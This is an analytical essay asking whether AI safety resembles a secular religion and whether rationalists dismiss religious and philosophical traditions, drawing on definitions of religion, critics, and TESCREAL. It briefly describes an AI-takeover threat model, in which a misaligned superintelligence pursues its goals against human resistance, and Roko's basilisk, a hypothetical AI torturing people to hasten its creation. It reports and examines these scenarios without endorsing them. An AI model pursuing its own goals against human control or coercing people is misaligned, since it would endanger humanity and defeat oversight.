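# Is AI Safety a Secular Religion, and Do Rationalists Dismiss Religion and Philosophy Too Quickly?

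## The two complaints and the people they concern

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Much of it grew out of two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, which critics have often compared to a religion. These critics say that people who warn about superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task) have replaced God with a machine. Outsiders and some members of the communities make a separate complaint, that rationalists and effective altruists dismiss religious and philosophical traditions without studying them.

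The comparison with religion reached American television in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. When he left on 8 September, he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure around it, though not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

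Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. He replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Other replies were hostile. Some people called the post a publicity stunt. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) attributed that suspicion to the thrill of destructive power and to deep public distrust of the industry. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had feared AI before joining either lab, and that effective altruists experienced in handling the media had helped to stage his departure. Goertzel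 granted that the fear seemed heartfelt. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, went on Jesse Watters's Fox News programme. In a repost of the interview, he describes people alarmed about AI as atheists who have "created something they believe is God".

### Who the communities are

The rationalists are the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. They are unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, drew heavily on the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, a predicted point at which AI improves itself so fast that the human era ends or is transformed. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes the movement as having two aims, to improve human reasoning and to stop AI from destroying humankind. The movement's favourite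 tools are decision theory and Bayesian statistics, a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

Effective altruism, or EA, uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a higher priority with longtermism, the view that the long-term future is, in MacAskill's words, "a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in Religion News Service, *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race*, 2026). If future people matter and there could be vast numbers of them, preventing extinction can outrank almost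 any present cause. Funding followed, and Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

AI-safety researchers share a line of work but not a creed. Many of them came to the field through EA or LessWrong, though others did not. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, yet neither Dario Amodei, its chief executive, nor Daniela Amodei, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. So a critic who explains the psychology of rationalists has not explained the beliefs of everyone in the field.

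Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and consider restraint the greater danger. They include investors and founders, and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) counts President Trump among them.

These people are divided over the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Companies are trying to build systems that outdo humans at nearly every mental task, including building AI, so each improvement may speed up the next. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intended. A system with other goals and greater abilities than ours could pursue those goals against human resistance, and humanity might not survive. People dispute every step of this argument, and those who accept all of them still disagree widely about the odds.

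### Who calls it a religion, and what for

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar charge before Lonsdale did. In June 2023 he attacked people worried about AI risk as an "apocalypse cult" that, according to The Economist, was holding back a splendid future in which humanity could reach for the stars. Both investors use the comparison to resist regulation, because if the warnings are a sect's doctrine, a legislature has no more reason to act on them than on any other religious teaching.

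Not everyone on the American right agrees with them. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes a public debate between Lonsdale and Joe Allen, once the "transhumanism editor" of Steve Bannon's podcast, who called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" and complained that the technology deranges children. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits.)

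The Trump administration made a different accusation. Scribner reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In the remarks Scribner quotes, the president said that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", but did not mention effective altruism. His adviser David Sacks had been making a related case since the previous year. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for a worldwide campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries also differ in their governments, media and recent economic history, so the polls cannot show that one funder caused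 the gap. The administration's campaign alarmed people in EA. Miller, in *Geoffrey Miller's quick takes*, called it the most serious public-relations crisis in the movement's history and complained that nobody was responding.

The charges of "hoax" and "religion" are hard to reconcile, because a hoaxer knows the story is false and a believer thinks it is true. The events of September are evidence against a hoax. Coxon, as Goertzel retells it, quit two months before his equity vested, and Hubinger said publicly that his own employer had no plan. These events don't count against Lonsdale's charge of religion, because believers make sacrifices too. Nor do they support the forecast, since people have been sincerely wrong about the end of the world many times.

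Critics on the other side apply the same word to the companies. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" that has captured the whole industry. According to Maréchal, its believers expect to create all-knowing and all-powerful beings, upload their own minds and merge with the machines, and hand the universe to a successor species. Maréchal's main example is Elon Musk, and the essay draws on TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's acronym for seven futurist movements, including rationalism and effective altruism, that they treat as one bundle. Maréchal wants governments to stop treating the industry's predictions as settled fact and to defend democracy against the people who make them. Solnit's subtitle likewise sets "the worshippers of machines" against human beings.

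Some critics are more interested in religion or culture than in a particular law. Sammons (2026), writing for a Catholic magazine in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, objects to a new religion that rivals and apes the Church. Geoff Shullenberger took up the comparison to religion as cultural criticism in the *Washington Post* in August 2026. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, does the same in The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

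These critics do not all mean the same people. Andreessen's cult consists of people who want to slow AI down, while Maréchal's can also include people who want to speed it up. If the religion is defined by faith in a nearly omnipotent machine, then many accelerationists belong to it too, and the charge favours neither side in a dispute over regulation. Some of the evidence comes from Andreessen himself, whose later manifesto repeats the phrase "we believe", which SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) interprets as a creed. The Economist calls the backlash against the rationalists a "religion of the engineers" in its own right.

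Dismissing the investors because they stand to gain from light regulation would repeat what they do to their opponents. An investor's interests and an atheist's longing for meaning are both reasons to check an argument carefully, but neither shows that the argument is wrong.

### Three claims in one word

Calling AI safety a religion conflates three claims. The first is that the movement looks or works like a religion, with prophets, creeds and an apocalypse. The second is that its ideas come from religious ones, or that its members adopted them to replace a lost faith. The third is that forecasts of AI catastrophe are false, or deserve less trust than they would otherwise get. Only the third claim bears directly on whether AI is dangerous.

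Giving What We Can shows how different the claims can be. Its pledge of 10% of one's income has the form of a tithe, and a historian might be able to trace it back to the tithe. Whether the money prevents malaria depends on mosquitoes, drugs and bed nets. The resemblance to a tithe helps explain why people find the pledge attractive, but a donor can't use it to estimate how many children the money saves.

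On the Watters programme, Lonsdale likens the movement to a religion with the word "God", hints at its origins with "atheists", and leaves viewers to infer that it is unreliable. Torres is more explicit about the origins. SSRC quotes Torres describing a "bunch of 20th-century atheists" whose lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides and who now offer the public a secular religion, meaning a movement without gods that has the function or form of a religion.

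Fewer published pieces go as far as arguing that the resemblance to religion makes claims about AI risk unreliable. A student of philosophy and religious studies does so in *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay for a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student is 95% confident that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that the parallel should make the predictions at least somewhat less credible, but is unsure by how much. The student admits to reaching this conclusion because of a distrust of anything that looks like a religious narrative, and expects readers with other views of religion to conclude otherwise, as a Christian might well not find the parallel insulting.

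An argument that AI safety is unreliable because it resembles or descends from religion needs a further premise, and there are two serious candidates. The first is that similar movements have nearly always been wrong about the end of the world, which would give a new one poor odds. The second is that people hold the forecast because it makes their lives meaningful. They would then go on holding it whatever the evidence, so a listener could learn very little from the fact that they believe it. The first premise needs evidence about past movements, and the second needs evidence about present believers. The second argument is also weaker when a listener can check the reasoning directly.

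Loss of faith is also a poor explanation for how widely the worry has spread. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. A gap left by religion might explain the worry on a forum full of atheists, but most American adults still profess a faith. Sacks could answer that a paid campaign spread the fear to the public, but that would attribute it to advertising rather than to the loss of faith Lonsdale describes.

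Defenders sometimes accept the resemblance to religion and don't see it as a problem. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that atheists have looked for purpose and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and finds nothing sinister in that. The article adds that if working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, then so much the better for religion. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses "religion" as an insult, but it doesn't address whether the forecasts are reliable.

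### The complaint about neglected traditions

Religions and philosophical schools have spent centuries on questions that rationalists also take up, such as what a mind is, how to live when you expect the world to end, and what the living owe to people not yet born. The second complaint is that rationalists treat most of this work as discredited, and so learn its best arguments late or never. A person can believe this without thinking AI safety is a religion or doubting any of its forecasts.

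One complaint finds the communities too religious, and the other finds them too ignorant of religion. Both can be true, because people may repeat ideas they never studied. Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, shows how this could happen. In it, a future AI tries to hasten its own creation by torturing forever anyone who heard of it and failed to help. Epstein, in The MIT Press Reader, calls this "AI hell". Theologians have long argued over a similar role for hearing the gospel, asking what happens to people it never reached and whether a missionary does a favour to someone who listens and then refuses. LessWrong, which Epstein describes as almost entirely atheist, arrived at much the same puzzle through decision theory. The Basilisk was hardly the forum's doctrine, since Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, and its inventor may have known the theological parallel. But a reader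 who did not know it would have mistaken an old problem for a new one and missed the old answers.

Leah Libresco's conversion to Catholicism points the other way. She gives discussions on the rationalist internet part of the credit for it, and she had admired the rationalists' devotion to truth and their search for ways to set bias aside. Her spouse, who wrote Plough's *Simulating religion*, finds the rationalists by turns fascinating and frightening. One convert is little evidence of how most rationalists treat religion, but her case does suggest that their habits of thought allow people to consider it seriously.

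### An order for the questions

A fair judge would first ask whether AI safety resembles a religion, because "religion" has several definitions and the verdict may depend on which one is used. The judge would then ask where the movement's beliefs came from and what their origin can prove about their truth. The record of failed prophecies is usable only after that, because one has to know what kind of movement this is before choosing past movements to compare it with. The judge would also ask whether the community notices and corrects its mistakes, since a group that does has earned more trust than its resemblance to a sect would suggest.

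The complaint that rationalists neglect religious and philosophical traditions needs to be judged separately. That requires establishing what rationalists rejected and why, then deciding how much study a tradition deserves before someone sets it aside. The answers matter more for the danger of AI if forecasts of that danger rest on disputed beliefs about minds, God or the direction of history, so a fair judgment also requires checking which of those beliefs the forecasts depend on. Finally, Lonsdale's viewers had religious and political beliefs of their own, which may affect how they respond to a warning like Coxon's, whether or not it is sound.

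## Deciding whether AI-safety writing resembles a religion

Scholars of religion do not agree about what a religion is. Paul Griffiths, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, thought that discussions of the term suggest "hardly anyone has any idea what they are talking about". Definitions are broadly either substantive, based on what people believe in, or functional, based on what the belief does for them. AI safety fails the well-known substantive definitions but meets some functional ones, at least for some of its members, so Lonsdale and the people he was mocking could each find a respectable scholar who agrees with them.

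### What the definitions let in

The anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor gave the classic substantive definition in 1871, defining religion as "belief in spiritual beings". He wanted a minimum broad enough to cover peoples whom other Europeans described as having no religion at all. His definition clearly covers the religions of the Navajo and the ancient Athenians, but it fits Buddhism poorly because some forms have no gods. Melford Spiro, a later anthropologist who used a similar definition, accepted that Theravada Buddhism was therefore not a religion. Most scholars now prefer a wider definition that includes impersonal powers such as karma or the Dao.

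A superintelligence would be a physical system running on computer chips, not a spirit or a cosmic order. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack wanted a criterion for religion that would include Allah and the Dao but exclude nations and economies, so he coined the word "superempirical" for things that are neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical. An AI is not superempirical, because it is empirical and is made by empirical things.

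Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving-car engineer who founded a church of AI, argued roughly that a machine able to do everything people ask of a god is a god for all practical purposes. In Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, the anthropologist Beth Singler compares his argument to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a human in conversation. She adds that a religious believer would find the idea ridiculous, because nobody can devise a God into being. Tylor's definition also counts against Levandowski's argument, because it concerns what kind of being a god is, not how much it can do.

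Functional definitions of religion do not require a god. In 1912, the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined a religion as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things (things a group sets apart and forbids) that unites its followers in one moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich identified religion with a person's ultimate concern, the one that organises all their other values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars who define religion by its function have counted nationalism, capitalism, Marxism, anti-racism, white supremacy and celebrity fandom as religions. The same definitions exclude some things that most people would call religious. Under Durkheim's definition, a Thai villager who wears an amulet against forest spirits is practising magic, and under Tillich's, the villager has only an everyday worry rather than an ultimate concern.

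The rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area are a plausible example of Durkheim's moral community, since many of them share friends, funders, a vocabulary and sometimes housing, though it is harder to say what they hold sacred. The wider field of AI safety is a worse fit. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the field, repeats an earlier description of it as an "epistemic community", whose members share methods, a commitment to long-term and catastrophic risks, and overlapping sources of funding. Apart from the specific risks, that description would also fit epidemiologists.

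Tillich defines religion as ultimate concern, so whether AI safety counts as a religion under his definition depends on the person. It is a religion for a researcher who has chosen a career, a city and a circle of friends with extinction in mind, but not for a colleague who does the work because it is interesting and pays the mortgage. The definition therefore can't be used to decide whether the field as a whole is a religion.

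### The objection that everything qualifies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, wrote the standard complaint about loose definitions of religion in Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). He had read a claim that environmentalism is a religion, with SUVs as sins, global warming as an apocalypse and recycling as a ritual, and he remembered similar articles about transhumanism, libertarianism, Apple and the operating system UNIX. In response, he applied the same kind of description to the least religious things he could think of. He gave medicine white-robed priests and a yearly ritual, the physical, and he gave the practice of not stepping in front of buses a commandment, holy places (crosswalks) and a terrible punishment for the wicked.

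The joke is effective against the habit of renaming ordinary features of any activity until they sound religious. Well-known figures become gurus, books become scriptures, and a hope of improving the world becomes an eschatology, a doctrine of how history ends. The joke is less effective against Tylor and Durkheim, who would both exclude pedestrians because they believe in no spirits and form no moral community. Alexander's objection therefore applies to a critic who says only that AI safety has prophets and a doomsday, but not to one who shows that it meets Durkheim's conditions.

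Alexander thinks the objection can go too far, because some movements do seem more religious to him than others. He can imagine someone building a philosophy of life around the environment but not around gun control, because environmentalism can supply a person's art, friends and way of life. He would call such a movement a culture or a "belief-based community". He concedes that members of such a community risk treating evidence against a core belief as an attack on who they are. This risk is relevant to the rationalists because their movement fits his description of a community far better than gun control does.

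His remaining complaint is that people say "religion" to suggest blind faith without having to show it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk speaker by speaker, has a clear example. The only speaker who makes the religion charge argues that people who predict doom make up a mechanism without evidence when asked for one, and that their talk therefore resembles the birth of a new religion. The accusation that they make up mechanisms is serious, and anyone can test it by reading the proposed mechanisms, but the comparison to religion adds only an insult. A LessWrong post called *is rationalism a religion* makes the same point about the word, and mocks the idea that writing a long denial proves the charge.

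### Counting features instead of finding an essence

Many scholars now list typical features of religions and count how many a movement has, instead of looking for one property that all religions share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with five features: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, benefits that participants expect from taking part, and a sense of being a distinct community. A movement with four of these would be a clear religion, one with three a borderline religion, and one with two a "quasi-religion".

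The rationalists clearly have the norms and the sense of community, but no superempirical beings. Worship and expected benefits are both arguable, so a strict judge would count two features and a generous judge four, and four are enough for a clear religion. A stricter version of the method requires belief in superempirical beings or powers, which excludes the rationalists whatever other features they have. Neither version is the single correct one, because a scholar may stipulate a definition for a purpose, and it is fair to criticize the definition for serving that purpose badly.

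Ninian Smart, a scholar of religion, described religion instead of defining it. In *The nature of a religion and the nature of secular worldviews*, first published in 1989, he distinguished seven dimensions. They are the ritual (worship and other regular practices), experiential (emotions such as awe and dread), narrative (a movement's stories), doctrinal (its systematic account of the world), ethical (rules and values), social (the group and its institutions) and material (buildings, art and sacred places).

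Smart applied his seven dimensions of religion to secular movements. Nationalism fit them very well, with its anthems, war memorials, heroes and pilgrimages to the capital, though it was somewhat short of doctrine. State Marxism also fit well. Scientific humanism fit poorly because its rituals are slight and its myths hardly extend beyond Galileo's quarrel with the Church. Still, Smart thought it inappropriate to call any of them religions, or even quasi-religions, because their followers mostly saw themselves as opposed to religion. He preferred to say that religious and secular worldviews "play in the same league". The seven dimensions can therefore show where AI safety resembles a religion, but Smart set no threshold for counting as one.

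### Scholars who find the likeness

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the comparison with religion more precisely than most. He had read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had argued since the late 1970s that people would one day copy their minds into machines. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit for it. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. These writers resent the limits of the body and look forward to leaving their bodies for a virtual world, where they could copy themselves endlessly and so never die.

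This is better evidence than a list of gurus and scriptures, because Geraci's three elements form one structure in which each gives a reason for the next. But Moravec and his populariser Ray Kurzweil were looking forward to the event. A typical warning about AI has a different structure, because the writer values the present world, fears losing it, and expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone rather than transform them. Just Tech's *the ai apocalypse* compares fears of superintelligence with the war of Gog and Magog, the crisis that in Jewish thought leads to messianic redemption. God guarantees that redemption, but Yudkowsky, who argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, offers no such guarantee.

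Geraci's other two elements, a heavenly world and a new body, do appear in the work of writers who have hopes for AI as well as fears. Ozy Brennan, the rationalist who wrote Asterisk's article on TESCREAL, told Religion News Service that many safety advocates expect AI to be able either to kill everyone or to let people live as "immortal superbeings" without scarcity. For those advocates, humanity gains both the world and the body if it gets alignment right. Readers can check whether a given piece of AI-safety writing expresses these hopes; papers on how to test a model for deception, for example, seldom mention immortality.

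In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci admits that a scholar of religion may see it everywhere, though he doubts that he is far wrong. He also grants that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike the ancient visionaries, argue from technical progress that anyone can measure. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he calls this more promising on its face than reporting a vision in the night. He still rejects their extrapolation, arguing that exponential growth runs into limits and that no one can predict surprises from a chart. These objections would apply equally to a forecast that did not resemble religion.

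Singler attributes the likeness to what she calls "epistemic osmosis". People who speculate about personhood and purpose absorb ideas that religions have circulated for centuries, and they may not notice they are doing it. She told Farsight that in the West these are mostly Protestant ideas about an all-knowing, all-powerful God. Some Hindus instead see AI as Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, who comes to restore the world at the end of the present age. Singler stays agnostic about whether any of these people are right and studies how they talk.

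In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) go further and suggest viewing AI as a millenarian project, one that expects a sudden and total transformation of the world, because a machine equal to human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. That is weak evidence by itself, since fusion power has also seemed to lie in the future for decades and fusion research isn't considered millenarian. Expecting a total transformation would justify the word, but people in AI vary a good deal in whether they expect one.

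Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, covers many of the same topics in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that promises escape from every human limit through superintelligence, space settlement and the end of death. Becker does more than most of these critics to argue that the promises are technically implausible.

### Roko's basilisk and the AI church

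Singler's best-known case is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 LessWrong thought experiment about eternal torture by a future AI. Her paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines the older religious arguments it draws on, including Pascal's wager, and the uproar that followed on the forum. She treats the expectation of a singularity with a will of its own as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that fall outside any recognised faith but work like one.

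The basilisk is good evidence that a community of atheists can reason its way to something like a vengeful god, but it is unclear how many of them believed in it. The forum's moderator wrote that the original post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", according to the announcement of Singler's (2016) paper in *dont read this post*. But *Roko's basilisk*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that people later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or inconsequential. It also notes that Yudkowsky banned the topic for five years. A Durkheimian might cite the ban as evidence of religion, since a forbidden subject looks like a sacred one. But Yudkowsky said he imposed it because the idea might harm people who read it, and biologists also sometimes withhold the details of a dangerous virus to prevent harm.

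In an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic* in The MIT Press Reader, Greg Epstein says the basilisk has a larger and more influential community of belief than Levandowski's church, though he allows that many people who entertain such scenarios may not be entirely serious. He thinks people in technology repeat religious patterns because humans evolved those patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future. If so, the patterns should appear wherever people face such anxieties, such as in cancer wards, and finding them among AI researchers shows little that is specific to AI.

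Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, is the one clear case of worship. It told the US tax authorities that its purpose was the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". According to Epstein, Levandowski closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation. He announced a revival in November 2023 and said a couple of thousand people had joined. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Cannon distinguished himself from Kurzweil, who, he said, would say that God doesn't exist "yet".

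Neither man was warning about AI, and people who do warn about it regard such worship as a hazard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Way of the Future when discussing how humanity might lose the ability to set its own goals. It raises the concern that an ideology urging people to hand that ability to machines could gain a following, even though some AI religions have not lasted long.

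### The machine God and those who fear it

Some people in the AI industry describe AI in religious terms. On 26 May 2026 the *New York Times* published an article by Cade Metz on how San Francisco's AI researchers had dismissed a warning from Pope Leo. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes it at length. Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tracks the performance of new models, told Metz that people say "matter-of-factly" that they want to build a machine God, and that they aren't joking. Jeremy Nixon, a co-founder of a well-known "hacker house" in the city, compared AI to the Second Coming. He said that he and his peers grew up on books like Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion* and came to see AI as a more real and more powerful alternative to God.

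Krishnan and Nixon give strong support to Lonsdale's claim that some atheists have put a machine in God's place. But Krishnan was reporting what other people say, and Nixon was describing a generation of scientists he has met, so the article cannot show how common the belief is. These are also not the people Lonsdale was attacking. Nixon's own start-up is trying to automate the creation of AI, and his hopes for AI are practical. He hopes it will cure diseases and bring about what many religions say their gods could do.

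Safety advocates can reply that they want to prevent a godlike AI, not worship one. This fully answers the charge of worship, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of religion, because religious people also try to keep dangerous powers away. The Thai villager with the amulet does not want to meet the forest spirits. Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and demons are as much a part of religion as gods are. Safety advocates differ from the villager in what they fear, because engineers can examine a model, measure what it does and, at least for now, switch it off, which nobody can do to a forest spirit.

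### TESCREAL and its critics

In their paper on TESCREAL, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat the people building advanced AI and the people worried about its dangers as one movement. Their central thesis concerns eugenics more than religion. According to the summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and keeps many of its discriminatory attitudes, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

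In the interview with Religion News Service, Torres compared the singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the final judgement and the freezing of corpses to resurrection, and added that the movement promises "a heaven in the literal heavens". In Torres's view, accelerationists and those they call "doomers" disagree about timing, but both want to colonise space and build a civilisation across galaxies. Epstein compares their quarrels to skirmishes between denominations.

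Brennan objects that this lumps opponents together. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Putting both men in one faith leaves out the disagreement that matters most to them and to any legislator who has to choose between their views.

In Asterisk, Brennan also grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions outsiders would find strange, for instance that human minds are not special and that intelligences descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed. But people can take part in a conversation without accepting every premise behind it, and many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.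 Brennan says Torres acts as though anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs holds them all. Some people have embraced the label, perhaps in fun. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores parts of AI's history that don't fit its story. He also blamed its inventors' habit of attacking critics on social media for the lack of serious scholarly engagement with the idea. Torres replied that what counts as polemic depends on the reader, that anger is reasonable when a movement is powerful and often racist, and that scholars are using the term more and more. *Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, still relies on the term to describe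 where AI safety came from.

Lazar's point about the missing strands is more damaging, because growing use of a term doesn't show that the term describes anything. Gebru and Torres chose seven movements that already overlapped, so finding overlap among them doesn't show that the bundle is real. To show that, someone would have to survey people who work on AI and see whether those who hold one of the beliefs usually hold the others, and whether people outside the field do not.

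*Whose Safety?* makes one observation that counts against Brennan's side. It argues that fear of an apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from building advanced AI, and in fact drives them to build it first. This fairly describes how some worried people came to found AI companies, but it fits poorly with those who want development to stop. Brennan has been to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity to extinction.

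### Scoring three movements on Smart's dimensions

Smart's seven dimensions can be used to compare AI safety with the campaign for nuclear disarmament, which also warned of the end of the world but which few people call a religion. Most of these critics skip such a comparison. In the table, 0 means absent, 1 slight, 2 clear and 3 central to the movement. Smart scored none of these movements and used no numbers, so all 21 scores are the author's judgement, and another judge could reasonably move many of them by a point. The AI safety column includes the communities that produce the writing, because texts alone have no ceremonies to score.

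| Dimension | AI safety | Accelerationism | Nuclear disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual | 1: a yearly Solstice, which most researchers never attend | 0: slogans, but no regular observance | 2: Easter marches and yearly Hiroshima ceremonies |
| Experiential | 2: dread, grief, a sense of mission | 2: exhilaration and wonder | 2: dread, mourning, solidarity |
| Narrative | 2: humanity at a threshold, with extinction or a great future beyond it | 2: intelligence climbing from age to age | 2: Hiroshima, and a clock near midnight |
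| Doctrinal | 3: a large body of argument about minds, goals and probability | 2: manifestos about markets, evolution and growth | 1: arguments about deterrence, with no general picture of the world |
| Ethical | 2: giving pledges and duties to future people | 1: a duty to build, with few rules for private life | 2: non-violence and refusal to take part |
| Social | 2: forums, shared houses, common funders | 1: a loose network of investors and online allies | 2: local branches, national campaigns, peace camps |
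| Material | 1: books and offices, few shared symbols | 1: mostly internet imagery | 3: the peace sign, paper cranes, the ruined dome at Hiroshima |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 14 |

The ritual score for AI safety rests mainly on the Secular Solstice, which rationalists have held each December since Raymond Arnold organised the first one in New York in 2011. People sing and hear speeches as the room gradually darkens, and after a moment of near-total darkness the lights come back. The songs celebrate human achievements and deal openly with death. The organisers deliberately borrowed from candlelit carol services, and the resemblance is clear. The score here is 1 because a person can spend a whole career in AI safety without hearing of the Solstice, though someone who thinks it central to the community could give a 2.

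Accelerationism's doctrinal score comes from documents such as Andreessen's 2023 manifesto and the early website of effective accelerationism, its best-known branch, with its pledge "to preserve the light of technocapital". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds a "quasi-religious faith" in technology in one strand of what AI executives say, which would support a higher score for emotion. The material score is the least certain in the column. Smart suggested that the skyscraper and the stadium might be the symbols of scientific humanism, and a critic could similarly add a point or two by counting data centres as the accelerationists' cathedrals.

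The disarmament campaign scores at least as high as AI safety, and no reasonable rescoring puts them far apart. A high score doesn't make the campaign a religion. But the campaign is an imperfect control, because Quakers and clergy of several churches marched in it and some of its ritual came directly from real religions, which accounts for part of its score.

Scientific humanism has the opposite bias, since it defines itself partly against religion. Smart's description of it would score about ten on the same scale. Like humanism, AI safety respects science and has broadly utilitarian ethics and little ceremony. It scores higher mainly because of emotion and narrative. Humanism's story includes a past conflict with the Church but no end of the world, while AI safety's story has an ending that may be close. Critics' comparison of the movement to a religion is therefore strongest on eschatology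 and much weaker on worship.

A group may also score low because it is new. Smart remarked that new groups may not yet have developed a material dimension, but that "with success come buildings". The rationalist community is less than twenty years old, so its scores for ritual and material culture could still rise, or they could fall if AI safety becomes an ordinary profession whose members have never read LessWrong.

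### Using the comparison as a guide

Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks people have been using the idea of a secular religion for the wrong purpose. In an August 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame, she argues that Torres uses the term to expose the community as one that looks logical and scientific but behaves like a religion. Scholars of religion soon learn, she writes, that setting out to correct or rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals". She wants the term to be "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that shows scholars where to look when people expect miracles in a coming age.

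Van Geuns traces the guidepost back to Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics". In 1904 Galton hoped that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", meaning that science should replace religion as the guide to statecraft and marriage. She sees a similar handover in AI executives' writing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes society itself as a form of advanced intelligence and thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress. In van Geuns's reading, the next stage moves that intelligence from whole societies into a company's model, and people rent it back by subscription.

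A reader looking only for fraud would probably miss that point, because it concerns ownership and holds whether or not Altman's predictions come true. Van Geuns's reading of Galton is also a problem for Gebru and Torres. She points out that eugenics was the normal science of its day, and its influence spread so widely, including to statistics, which developed alongside it, that a link to eugenics is not enough to discredit one movement. The philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg had earlier disagreed about whether an idea that passes from religion into secular thought stays religious.

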